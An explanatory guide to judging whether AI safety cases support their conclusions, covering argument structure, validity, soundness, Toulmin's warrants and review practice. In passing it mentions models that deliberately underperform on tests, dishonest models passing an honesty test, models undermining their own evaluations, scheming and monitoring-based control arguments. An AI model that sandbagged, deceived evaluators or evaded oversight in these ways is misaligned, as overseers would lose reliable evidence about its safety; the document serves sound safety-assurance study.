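# How to judge whether an AI safety argument supports its conclusion

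## What a safety case is and how its argument is built

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write safety cases to show a regulator why they should be allowed to operate. Since 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have adapted the idea to the most capable AI models, where the decision is usually whether a company may train a model, use it internally or release it to the public.

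The usual definition of a safety case comes from British defence procurement. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007) requires a contractor to produce a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The ministry's guidance for project teams, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), uses the same wording.

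Those adjectives describe three different requirements. A compelling case persuades its readers to accept the conclusion, a comprehensible case is one they can follow, and a valid case, in the logician's sense, is one whose conclusion must be true if all its premises are true. A case can easily meet one requirement and fail another. The argument "We put 500 dangerous requests to the model and it refused them all, so it will refuse the next one" is easy to follow and many people would find it persuasive, but it is invalid because the model could still comply with the 501st request. A formal proof ten thousand lines long may be valid even if nobody on the review board can follow it. A valid case can also have false premises, so it can conclude that a dangerous system is safe.

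The Ministry also required the argument to demonstrate that the evidence is sufficient, so it is not enough to submit test results and leave the reader to draw the conclusion. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) make the same point about AI in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They hold that a list of good practices the developer followed is not a safety case, because the claim has to concern an outcome (the system is safe enough) and "we tested it with the best available techniques" describes only a process. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe and the argument has to convince them otherwise.

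### From nuclear licences to AI models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Under that year's Nuclear Installations Act, a nuclear plant needs a licence before it may operate. One of the standard licence conditions requires the operator to write and maintain an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, *Safety Cases*, 2002).

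Other hazardous industries followed, mostly after disasters. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. The 1976 disaster at Seveso in Italy led to a European directive, and from 1984 British regulations required manufacturers handling dangerous substances to explain in writing how a major accident could happen at their site and what they were doing to prevent it. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen endorsed safety cases for the offshore oil industry only after 167 men died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. Barrell (1992), who ran the British regulator's offshore safety division, remarked that it often takes a major accident to make industry and government reconsider their rules.

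Safety case regimes mainly shifted the work of analysing hazards from regulators to operators. Under the older approach, regulators wrote detailed rules and operators complied with them. Wilkinson quotes a British regulation of 1965 that forbade anyone to use a power press until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. He credits rules of this kind, backed by active inspectors, with a sharp fall in accidents. Such rules work less well for a complex plant that few people outside the company understand. After the accidents of the 1960s to 1980s, critics also objected that following rules did not push developers to examine their systems as a whole. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to identify the hazards and argue that it controls them. An independent regulator then examines the argument and can forbid the activity if it finds the argument seriously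 deficient.

Safety cases understandably appealed to people who worried about AI. Buhl and colleagues point out that experts have little confidence about which precise measures would make an advanced model safe, and that any rules written today may soon be out of date. Their paper was one of two that brought the idea into the field in 2024. The earlier one, *Safety Cases* by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), treats a safety case as a rationale that a particular deployment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, with a probability below an agreed threshold, such as 0.1%. In the same year the AI Security Institute, the British government's institute for testing advanced models, adopted the Ministry of Defence definition. Its *Safety cases at AISI* describes a plan to sketch safety cases for models more capable than any that existed then, on the grounds that nobody yet knew how to write complete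 ones.

Safety engineers have had reservations about AI safety cases. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers borrowed the name and left out much of the practice. A traditional safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service, whereas most AI safety cases cover only whether a finished model is fit to release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, likewise want AI safety cases to address the whole system. The complaint is fair, although Buhl and colleagues describe the safety case as a living document that developers should start early and keep updating. It is also more about what developers should put into a safety case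 than about how a reader can tell whether its argument holds.

### Claims, argument steps and evidence

Every safety case has a top-level claim, which the rest of the document is meant to establish. The claim must be specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a developer claims that its model does not pose unacceptable risk when anyone with a free online account can use it. They define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The claim holds only until later improvements to the model exceed a stated margin, after which the developer must write a new safety case.

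Nobody can test a claim like that directly, so the author breaks it into sub-claims that together imply it, and keeps dividing those until each is small enough to check against evidence. The evidence may be test results, mathematical models, expert judgement or records of how the company works. An argument step links each claim to the sub-claims or evidence below it by giving the reason they support it. Logicians call that reason a warrant.

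Buhl and colleagues note that the word "argument" causes some confusion because different traditions use it differently. Some writers mean the link between one claim and one piece of evidence. Others mean the whole explanation of why the evidence is enough, and logicians also include the evidence and the conclusion. The safest usage is "argument step" for a single link and "argument" for the whole structure.

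Engineers usually draw the structure as a tree, with the top-level claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Two notations are common:

- Claims-Arguments-Evidence has a separate kind of box for each of the things in its name. The argument box holds the justification for moving from what is below it to the claim above.
- Goal Structuring Notation calls claims "goals" and puts them in rectangles. Parallelograms hold "strategies", which record how the author proposes to establish a goal, for instance by taking each possible route to catastrophe separately and arguing that it is closed.

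The choice between the two kinds of diagram matters less than what the author writes in the boxes. Either kind can also make people complacent. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) warned nuclear engineers of the "false comfort in complexity". The AI Security Institute is unsure how much formal structure suits AI, because most of the crucial details will depend on scientific disputes about experiments.

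### A chatbot and dangerous chemistry

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot and has to show that the chatbot will not give dangerous help with chemistry. A very small safety case would need four boxes.

1. Top-level claim: for the next twelve months, the chatbot on the company's public website will not give a person without chemistry training significant help towards making a chemical weapon.
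2. Argument step: such a person could not make progress without expert-level advice, so a chatbot that cannot give expert-level advice cannot give significant help.
3. Sub-claim: the chatbot cannot give expert-level advice on chemistry.
4. Evidence: professional chemists wrote 200 test questions. The chatbot answered 62 of them correctly, and people without training who had a search engine averaged 65.

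Support runs upwards from the test scores to the sub-claim, then through the argument step to the top-level claim. In Goal Structuring Notation, boxes 1 and 3 would be rectangles, and box 2 would be reworded as a strategy and drawn as a parallelogram. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence, boxes 1 and 3 would be claims and box 2 would be an argument.

These four boxes have an argument step between boxes 1 and 3 but none between boxes 3 and 4, which is easy to miss on a quick read. Nothing explains why a score of 62 out of 200 shows that the chatbot cannot give expert-level advice. The questions are a proxy task, a test task that stands in for a dangerous real-world activity, and somebody has to argue that they are a good stand-in. Perhaps the chemists wrote questions about theory, and the chatbot is much better at practical advice. On the diagram, the line from the evidence to the sub-claim would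 look the same with or without a reason attached. Feakins and colleagues found this gap in a published framework, where the claim that an AI system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack rested on evidence with no argument in between.

### Unable, prevented or not inclined

The chatbot's safety case is an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues sort AI safety arguments by the reason given for expecting no catastrophe, and three kinds matter most.

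- Inability: the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- Control: the model might be able to cause the harm if left to itself, but safeguards around it, such as monitoring, prevent this.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm but is not inclined to, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.

The fourth kind of argument, deference, is meant for a future in which people accept the judgment of credible AI advisers that other AI systems are safe. A developer can combine the kinds. The company with the chatbot could keep its top-level claim and support it instead with evidence that a filter blocks dangerous answers or that the model consistently refuses to give them.

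Inability arguments came first because they are the simplest. In a set of safety case sketches from 2024, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, called lack of capability probably the "cleanest argument" that the models of the day would not cause a catastrophe. Even so, a complete inability argument contains a good deal more than four boxes. On the account that Clymer and colleagues give, a developer has to establish all of the following:

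- A red team, meaning people who play the part of the attacker, has identified ways in which users or the model could cause the harm.
- The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans.
- The model fails the tasks even after the developer has trained it further for the purpose of passing them.
- That extra training reliably brings out whatever capability the model has.
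- The model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or the developer modifies it.
- The red team is about as good at finding routes to harm as real users and the model itself would be.

Clymer and colleagues single out the last of these as hard to justify, since a red team is unlikely to think of everything. Judged against this list, the case for the chatbot is weak. Nobody tried to train the chatbot to do better on the 200 questions, and nothing supports the promise of twelve months of safety.

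An inability argument also stops working once the model becomes capable. Buhl and colleagues expected developers to rely more on control and trustworthiness arguments as that happened, and warned that the methods for supporting those arguments were much less mature. Anthropic's three sketches concern a future developer that can no longer rule out that its model could cause a catastrophe or undermine the tests meant to assess it. Anthropic judged that none of the sketches fully dealt with the problem.

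Whichever kind of argument a developer chooses, Buhl and colleagues say the reviewer's job is to check whether the sub-claims imply the top-level claim and whether the evidence adequately supports the sub-claims. Neither check is easy to do well. Their paper also reports that critics have long accused safety cases of giving a false sense of assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence about whether safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. The existence of a safety case therefore gives a reader little reason to accept its conclusion.

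## Compelling, valid and sound arguments

The Ministry of Defence requires a safety case to be compelling and valid, but a case can be both and still rest on false premises. Logicians call a valid argument sound if its premises are true. Many good arguments are not valid, and logicians call these inductively strong when their premises make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it.

- An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when all its premises are true.
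- An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true.
- An argument is strong if its premises, when true, make the conclusion probable but not certain.
- An argument is compelling if it moves its readers to accept the conclusion, whether or not they should.

Whether an argument is compelling depends on who reads it, unlike its validity, soundness and strength. For example, the same safety case may convince a board of directors but not a chemist.

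Strength comes in degrees, while an argument is either valid or not. New information can also make a strong argument weak even though its premises are still true. Suppose a model refused 990 of the last 1,000 dangerous requests that users sent, and its developer infers that it will refuse the next one. The argument looks strong until someone notices that 950 of the requests were copies of a single message. The model still refused 990 of them, but that is now only weak evidence that it will refuse the next one. New information can't weaken a valid argument in this way, because its premises guarantee the conclusion whatever else turns out to be true.

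Practically every real safety case is strong at best. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), the computer scientist John Rushby accepts that an assurance case (a safety case widened to cover properties such as security) cannot provide unequivocal proof. Writers on the subject therefore often use "sound" more loosely than logicians do. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues call a case sound if its deductive steps are valid and its other steps cross a credibility threshold set in advance. A case can be sound in that sense and still have a false conclusion. The meaning of "compelling" also varies. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (2017), Rushby uses it to describe a justification's merit, and calls a justification compelling only if no credible remaining doubt would change the conclusion. When a developer calls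 its safety case sound or compelling, it is worth finding out which meaning it intends. The stricter meanings are more useful for judging an argument because they separate the truth of the premises from anyone's opinion of them.

### Four arguments about AI models

An argument can be compelling without being sound, and sound without being compelling. The facts in these examples are invented.

1. Compelling and sound: "This model runs only on a computer with no network connection. No program that runs only on such a computer can send an email. So this model cannot send an email." Suppose an engineer has taken out the network hardware. Both premises are true, the conclusion follows, and almost anyone would accept it.
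2. Compelling and unsound: "Every model that passes the honesty test is honest. This model passed the honesty test. So this model is honest." The conclusion follows, and the name of the test makes the first premise easy to believe. But suppose several dishonest models have passed because the questions leaked into their training data. Then the first premise is false.
3. Sound and unconvincing: "This model will never mislead its developers. So it will not mislead them next week." Suppose the model really never will. The argument is then sound, but nobody who doubted the conclusion would grant the premise.
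4. Unsound and unconvincing: "A tester asked the model whether it was safe, and it answered yes. So it is safe." An unsafe model could give the same answer, and few readers would be moved.

Showing that an argument is unsound removes a reason to believe its conclusion, but it does not show that the conclusion is false. The model that passed the honesty test may be honest even if the argument for its honesty is unsound. Similarly, a reviewer who shows that a safety case is unsound has not shown that the model is dangerous, and does not need to, because the developer bears the burden of proof.

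Even if the argument about next week is sound, it is circular, because its premise already contains its conclusion. It therefore gives a doubtful reader no reason to accept that conclusion. A safety case has to provide such a reason as well as be sound.

### What a reader can check from the page

Validity depends on an argument's form, not its subject. The argument about the honesty test has the form "every A is B, this is an A, so this is B", which is valid whatever A and B stand for. A reader can therefore check that the argument is valid without knowing anything about the model.

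Checking the validity of a safety case mostly means checking that its steps fit together. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) describe their method for building and examining safety cases. They explain that if a step relies on a claim, the argument beneath it must establish exactly that claim, not a similar one. If the lower part of a case establishes that a model gives no dangerous advice in English, but the upper part relies on the model giving no dangerous advice at all, the case is invalid, and anyone who reads the two claims carefully can see this.

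A computer can do only some of this checking. Patrick Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) gives a small program which states that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, and wrongly concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. A person sees at once that "bank" has changed its meaning, but the computer handles only the symbols. The word "aligned" could easily cause the same error in an AI safety case. A developer might show that its model is aligned in the sense of following instructions, and then rely on a premise about models that are aligned in the sense of wishing people well. Bloomfield and Rushby report that many assurance arguments use the terms in their claims inconsistently.

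Soundness also requires true premises, and a reader can't confirm those from the text alone. The last section said that the chatbot scored 62 out of 200 on its chemistry test. That statement would read the same if somebody had marked the answers wrongly, or had tested an earlier version than the one the company released. A reader can ask for the laboratory's records, but those are documents too, so the reader eventually has to trust someone who examined the system. Rushby, in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, says that full knowledge of a system's safety would require omniscience, so the best people can achieve is well-justified belief.

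A reader can sometimes show that an argument is unsound just by reading it and finding an invalid step or a pair of contradictory premises. But outside pure logic and mathematics, reading an argument is not enough to show that it is sound.

### Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency

If readers can't establish whether the premises are true, and hardly any real argument is valid, they need another way to tell good arguments from bad ones. Informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, offers three tests. Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair set them out in their 1970s textbook *Logical Self-Defense*, and Trudy Govier based her textbook, *A Practical Study of Argument*, on almost the same list.

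- Acceptability: does the reader have good reason to accept the premises?
- Relevance: do the premises count in favour of the conclusion?
- Sufficiency: do the premises, taken together, give enough support for it?

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example that the NASA engineer Michael Holloway invented to teach assurance cases. A teenager, Jon, wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game, and Jon's father wants to know that Tim is a safe driver. Jon offers four premises: Tim has met all the legal requirements, he has never had an accident, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing is going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual.

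The father might accept that Tim has a licence, which he can ask to see, but be less ready to accept the clean record if he has only Jon's word for it. All four premises are relevant, though a reputation among teenagers may be weak evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby hesitate over sufficiency. They would like to see statistics on young men's driving before deciding that these four premises are the right ones and are enough.

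Each test covers something that validity leaves out. The acceptability test is needed because an argument can be valid even when nobody has any reason to believe its premises. Acceptability is also a more practical standard than truth, since a reader can judge whether the author has given good reasons for a premise even when they can't find out for certain whether it is true. Circular arguments fail this test. For example, if someone argues that a model will behave next week because it will always behave, anyone who doubts the conclusion has no better reason to accept the premise.

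An argument's premises need to be relevant to its conclusion because, in standard logic, contradictory premises validly imply every conclusion. Suppose a 400-page safety case states on page 12 that all the company's staff can use a model, and on page 300 that only the safety team can. Together, those statements validly imply that the model is safe and also that it is not. Both arguments fail the relevance test because the contradiction has nothing to do with safety.

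Sufficiency is probably the most useful standard in practice. The argument from 990 refusals and the argument from the model's own assurance are equally invalid, but the first is plainly better, at least until someone notices the copied messages. Judging arguments by sufficiency lets the reader recognize that difference. It also lets the reader require more evidence when the stakes are higher. A developer may have enough evidence to release a chatbot that recommends films but nowhere near enough to let the same model run a power station.

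Sufficiency is hard to assess because deciding how much evidence is enough takes judgement, and there is no procedure for it. Rushby complains that there is no satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess arguments whose premises only make the conclusion probable. He and Bloomfield would prefer fewer such arguments.

### Should every step be deductive?

A step in an argument is deductive if its supporting claims guarantee its conclusion, and inductive if they only make it probable. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends that steps be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". This doesn't make the conclusion certain, because the evidence at the bottom of the argument comes from tests and observations, and people have to judge whether it is weighty enough to accept. Once they accept it, the claims above it should follow by logic.

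Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, gives two reasons for preferring deductive steps to inductive ones. A large safety case has more steps than anyone can hold in mind, so reviewers have to check them one at a time. They can do this with a deductive step because they only need to decide whether its premises imply its conclusion. With an inductive step, the author has admitted to a gap between the two. If the gap is insignificant, the author could have called the step deductive. If another part of the case fills the gap, the reviewer has to find that part and is no longer checking one step at a time.

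Rushby's other reason is that nobody can tell how big the gap is. Take a step in which two claims, p₁ and p₂, make a conclusion c probable:

p₁ and p₂ suggest c.

Some missing assumption, a, would make the step deductive:

p₁ and p₂ and a imply c.

Doubt about the original step is doubt about a, and it is hard to estimate that doubt before anyone has written a down. Bloomfield and Rushby write that every inductive step "harbors an anonymous doubt". Once the author writes a into the case, it is a warrant (they call it a side-claim) and needs support like any other claim. If the author can't work out what a is, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a placeholder that reads "something missing here", with no evidence beneath it, as a reminder that the step is imperfect.

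Barrett and colleagues try this on a hypothetical AI safety case. One of its claims is that the company would take at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take the AI system offline. Three sub-claims support it, about monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency shutdown. Doing all three well does not guarantee that the company meets the seven-day limit, because it might delay between them. Barrett and colleagues add a side-claim that the company performs them in sequence and without delay, which makes the step valid. A reviewer can now ask whether a company would really move that fast in a crisis.

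Philosophers have long doubted this approach. Govier named it "natural language deductivism" as an insult, because she thought it misrepresented how people argue. Bloomfield and Rushby adopted the label "with pride". They reply that a safety case is not an everyday debate, and that their premises need only be reasonable or plausible for the conclusion to be so too.

Graydon has a more awkward objection. He says most safety cases argue roughly that the engineers searched adequately for hazards and are acceptably managing every hazard they found, so they are acceptably managing all hazards. An accident caused by a hazard that nobody had found would refute the conclusion. Changing the first premise to "the engineers have found all the hazards" would make the argument deductive. But the engineers would know no more than before, and Graydon says the change "would merely relocate the unavoidable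 induction".

Graydon mainly criticizes the wider project of translating safety arguments into symbolic logic so that computers can check them. He surveyed twenty papers that proposed doing this in some form and found no substantial evidence in any of them that it helps. Bloomfield and Rushby keep their claims in ordinary language, so some of his criticisms do not apply to their method, but the evidence he cites about real errors does. When William Greenwell and colleagues examined three safety arguments, they found 45 fallacies of seven kinds, none of which was strictly an error of logical form. In 16 cases the author had given inappropriate reasons for the claim, and in ten the language was ambiguous.

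Many of these errors would remain even if the arguments were rewritten as valid steps. In one of Graydon's examples, an author asserts a rule that if reviewers have read the code and it has passed its unit tests, the software will meet its deadlines. Any argument that applies this rule correctly is valid, but the rule is nonsense because the review and the tests may have nothing to do with speed.

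Bloomfield and Rushby can reply that the nonsense is now in writing, and that their method requires somebody to justify it. They are right, and this helps a reviewer who goes on to challenge the added premise. But a reader who stops after seeing that the argument is valid is worse off than before, because what used to be a visible gap is now a premise that looks like a fact. Which of these happens more often is an empirical question. Graydon sketched experiments on the benefits and drawbacks of formal arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby rely mostly on reasoning, and on some success in training engineers and managers. On that evidence, making steps deductive is a good way to find doubts, but doing so is not a good reason to trust the argument more.

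### A red team with 1,000 hours

Suppose a developer writes: "A red team spent 1,000 hours looking for a way past our model's safeguards and found no bypass, so there is none." The argument is invalid, since the red team could have missed something. The developer can repair it by adding a universal premise:

1. A red team searched for 1,000 hours and found no bypass.
2. If a bypass exists, any red team that searches for 1,000 hours will find it.
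3. Therefore no bypass exists.

This version is valid, although nobody has done more testing or improved the safeguards. A reader who doubted the step from the search to the conclusion now has the same reason to doubt the second premise. That premise is almost certainly false, because it covers every bypass, however obscure, and every red team, however inexperienced. One bypass that some team missed in 1,000 hours and somebody else found later would refute it.

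A failed search can be evidence that something is absent. Graydon describes a householder who opens her garage, sees no car and concludes that there is none. That is a good argument, and he says we should accept its conclusion to a degree limited by the adequacy of her search. Her search is adequate because she can see the whole garage at a glance and cars are large. A red team's failure to find a bypass is weaker evidence that none exists, because the team can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs users might type, and a bypass may not be recognizable until it works.

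So we need to judge how good the red team's search was, and a narrower premise makes that easier. The developer could claim that this red team, in 1,000 hours, would find any bypass that an ordinary user could find in a day. The argument would then support only the conclusion that there is no bypass an ordinary user could find in a day. This is weaker than the developer wanted, but the premise can be tested. The developer could plant 20 bypasses of this kind in a copy of the system and count how many the red team finds.

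If the team finds 19 of the 20 planted weaknesses, the one it missed refutes the premise as written. The developer can weaken the premise to say that the team finds nearly all such weaknesses, but then the step is inductive again. If the team finds all 20, the premise survives, but the developer still has to argue that the result extends to weaknesses nobody planted. The induction is now in the evidence, where Bloomfield and Rushby want it, but Graydon is right that it is still there. A developer faces the same difficulty in trying to meet Clymer and colleagues' requirement that a red team be about as good as real users at finding routes to harm.

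### Is a persuaded reader evidence?

A safety case usually succeeds when a reader accepts it, but even a competent reader who has tried hard to find fault can accept an unsound argument.

If a critical reader finds no flaw in an argument, that is some evidence that the argument is sound, and its strength depends on how well the reader searched. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that good evidence has to discriminate between a claim and its negation. A competent critic's verdict does this to some extent, since such a critic should reject more bad arguments than good ones. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend competent and diligent outside reviewers as a defence against confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as support for what one already believes. It is also unclear what could replace a reader's judgement, since someone has to judge whether each premise is true.

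Critical readers do catch sweeping premises. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers describe how they examined an argument that Google DeepMind had published about one of its Gemini models. One premise was that people working under the company's ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers judged that this premise rested more on "an intuitive analogy" than on evidence, and they found counter-examples. They could challenge the premise because Google DeepMind had written it down.

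One objection to relying on reviewers' approval is that reviewers miss flaws. Graydon reports that when two people reviewed the same safety arguments, each overlooked some fallacies that the other had flagged. He also points out that assessors who agree may all be wrong, and that if they disagree widely, at least some of them must be. Reviewers who trained in the same field as the developers are particularly likely to share their blind spots, so a second or third approval from such reviewers adds less than it seems to.

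Approval is also weaker evidence that an argument is sound when the developer has revised the argument to get it. A developer can show a draft to a reviewer, fix whatever the reviewer objects to, and repeat this until the objections stop. Some changes will improve the argument, but others will only make it harder to object to, and the final approval doesn't show which kind were made. The reviewer also usually depends on the developer for information, and cannot object to an undisclosed test result.

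A critic's being persuaded is usually only weak evidence that an argument is sound. The evidence is stronger if the critic would have been likely to object to a bad argument. It counts for more if the reviewer has rejected other safety cases, has seen the raw test results, and does not need the developer's goodwill. It also helps if the reviewer has published the objections that failed, because other people can then see what the reviewer checked. A reader who is told only that independent experts approved a safety case has none of this information.

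## Stating the claim and the warrants

A reader has to know exactly what the conclusion is before judging whether an argument supports it, so the top-level claim comes first. "The model is safe" is almost never definite enough, because two people can accept it and still disagree about what would show it to be false.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits both the values a property may take and the uncertainty about whether the property will stay within those values. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* draws on guidance from other safety-critical industries and recommends first finding out what decision the safety case is meant to support. The author then has to settle five things.

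- The property. If the developer promises that the model will not cause severe harm, it has to say how much harm is severe. The reviewers found that New York's RAISE Act draws the line for catastrophic harm at 50 deaths or severe injuries or $1 billion of property damage, while a British government scale starts severe harm at 101 deaths. An accident that killed 70 people would be catastrophic in New York and less than severe in Britain.
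- The system. The claim may concern the bare model, or the model together with its tools, its memory and the people who supervise it. The reviewers drew up a plausible system for using a model inside a company and counted eleven components, of which the language model was one. Tools and memory can give a model information and abilities that it lacks on its own, so tests of the bare model don't settle a claim about the whole system.
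- The setting. This covers who will use the system, for what, with which permissions and under whose oversight. "Internal use" might mean one research team or every employee of a very large company.
- The period of validity. A date is not enough, because developers keep trying to make their models more capable, and an inability argument can fail as soon as they succeed. The author should also list the changes that would end the claim early.
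- The threshold of acceptable risk.

Researchers disagree about whether the threshold should be a number. Clymer and colleagues use an agreed probability of catastrophe, such as 0.1%. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) prefer to claim, without giving a figure, that a model poses no "unacceptable" cyber risk. They argue that nobody can yet measure such risks reliably, and that linking test scores to a number would suggest more rigour than exists. This is honest, but nobody can refute a claim that a risk is acceptable until somebody has said what would be unacceptable. The best compromise is probably to set a numerical threshold for something people can measure, such as how well a user performs a task with the model's help, and to argue separately that this level of performance is tolerable.

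The wording of the claim also affects how confident anyone can be in it. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can claim that a system poses no cyber risk, or only that the chance of losses above a stated sum is below a stated percentage. The first claim is stronger, so the same evidence gives less reason to believe it.

### Making a vague claim testable

Suppose a software company wants an AI agent to write and run code on its systems, and the company claims in its draft safety case that "the agent is safe". The company could improve the claim in five steps.

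1. Property: the company's main worry is losing its customers' data, so it writes "the agent will not permanently delete customer data".
2. System: engineers will use more than the bare model, so "the agent" becomes "version 4 of the agent, with its code-running tools and its memory of earlier tasks".
3. Setting: the company adds "while our 40 engineers use it to maintain software and approve every change it makes to live systems".
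4. Period: it adds "for six months, or until we change the model, the tools, the memory or the approval rule".
5. Threshold: it replaces "will not" with "has at most a one in 1,000 chance of".

The full claim is now that version 4 of the agent, with its tools and memory, has at most a one in 1,000 chance of permanently deleting customer data over six months, while 40 engineers use it to maintain software and approve every change to live systems. The claim expires sooner if any of those conditions changes. It is clumsy, but it limits both the number of permanent deletions (zero) and the uncertainty about that number (one in 1,000). A single deletion in the first week would be very strong evidence against the claim, though it would not strictly refute it, since unlikely things happen.

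The company can also use the new wording to work out how much evidence it needs, which it couldn't do with "the agent is safe". If the engineers give the agent 20,000 similar tasks in six months, a one in 1,000 chance over the period is about one in 20 million per task. To support that figure with 95% confidence from test results alone, the company would have to run about 60 million realistic tasks without a deletion. It can't run that many, so it needs another kind of argument, perhaps one about backups that the agent can't reach.

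### Toulmin's warrants

Once the claim is settled, a reader can ask why the evidence supports it. Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) is the standard philosophical treatment of this question. In his example, someone says that Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. If a listener asks why being born in Bermuda makes Harry a British subject, the speaker has to give a rule, that people born there are generally British subjects, rather than more facts about Harry. Toulmin called the facts "data" and the rule a "warrant".

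His full scheme has six parts. The small safety case for the chatbot with the chemistry test needs all of them, because it included no reason why a score of 62 out of 200 showed that the chatbot couldn't give expert advice. The right-hand column adds the missing reason, using invented facts.

| Part | Harry | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | The chatbot cannot give expert-level advice on chemistry |
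| Data | Harry was born in Bermuda | The chatbot answered 62 of 200 questions correctly |
| Warrant | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | A chatbot that could give expert-level advice would answer at least 150 correctly |
| Backing | The nationality laws | Twelve professional chemists took the test, and all of them scored above 150 |
| Qualifier | Presumably | Probably |
| Rebuttal | Unless both his parents were foreign, or he has become an American | Unless the chatbot underperformed deliberately, or is better at practical advice than at test questions |

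Logicians traditionally call both the data and the warrant "premises". Toulmin thought this hid a difference between them that is useful to a reviewer. A reviewer can challenge the data by checking the test records, but has to challenge the warrant by asking for its backing. Here the backing is weak even if the records are perfect, because it comes from the twelve chemists. People who can give expert advice have usually learned the theory as well, but a chatbot might have picked up one without the other. The chemists' scores therefore support a rule about people, and the argument depends on a rule about chatbots.

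Studypedia's *Argumentation*, a university handout, turns the same six parts into questions for students. Its question for the rebuttal, "When is the warrant invalid?", is worth asking at every step of a safety case, and safety engineers call the answers defeaters.

### Argument blocks and side-claims

Safety engineers have adopted warrants, though they don't always call them that. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes the arguments in Assurance 2.0 as "bridging rules" that connect what is known or assumed to the claim, and Toulmin also compared warrants to bridges. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence, the warrant goes in a side-claim, a box beside the argument box.

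Toulmin separated the warrant from the data because the warrant justifies the step from the data to the claim. Assurance 2.0 treats the warrant as one more claim that has to be true along with the others. Barrett and colleagues explain that each deductive step then uses only two rules of logic. The author uses one to join the sub-claims with "and", and the other to infer the conclusion from the fact that the sub-claims are all true and the premise that, if they are, the conclusion is true.

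Authors who use this notation also choose from a small set of standard steps. Bloomfield and Netkachova proposed five "blocks" in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (2014), and each needs a different kind of warrant.

- Decomposition divides a claim into parts. The warrant is that the list of parts is complete and that what is true of every part is true of the whole.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent or similar. The warrant is that the two are alike in the ways that matter.
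- Concretion gives a vague claim a precise meaning, as the software company did for its agent. The warrant is that the precise claim still covers what people were worried about.
- Calculation or proof derives a value from other values. The warrant is that the formula fits the real system.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to evidence. The warrant is that the evidence really does establish that claim, and not merely a similar one.

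The second half of the warrant for decomposition is easy to forget. Suppose a developer divides the risk from a model into ten kinds and shows that each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. If one in 1,000 is the highest acceptable risk, each kind is acceptable on its own, but the chance of at least one disaster is about one in 100, which is too high.

Substitution can go wrong when the two things differ in the respect that caused the worry. In a hypothetical example from Barrett and colleagues, no new type of cyberattack has ever caused more than $1 billion of losses within seven days of its detection, and a developer infers that a new type of attack made with AI will not do so either. The inference needs the warrant that AI-enabled attacks will do damage no faster than earlier ones, which is what someone worried about AI would dispute. Barrett and colleagues use the argument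 to show where an author would have to cite an outside theory about how attacks spread, and they do not present it as a strong one.

Authors often leave out side-claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that it omits them for conciseness and that a real safety case would have to state and justify them. Diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation leave other gaps. According to the 2026 paper on quantitative confidence, experts reading one have to judge for themselves whether a goal needs all of its sub-goals or only one, and whether two pieces of support are independent.

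### A separate argument for confidence

A safety case can become too long to follow if it states every warrant and its backing. To avoid this, *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon, 2011) proposes splitting the case into a safety argument, which covers the hazards and what the engineers have done about them, and a confidence argument, which gives the reasons for believing the safety argument.

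The author marks each point where the safety argument relies on an unproved assertion. The assertion may be that some sub-claims support the claim above them, that a piece of evidence is good enough, or that a definition or other context is appropriate. For each point, the author explains in the confidence argument what is still unknown and why that is tolerable.

For example, the software company's safety argument might include the claim that staff can restore any data the agent deletes, with a successful practice run as evidence. In the confidence argument, the company would explain that staff practised on a full copy of the live database, admit that they did so only once, and explain why it thought that was enough.

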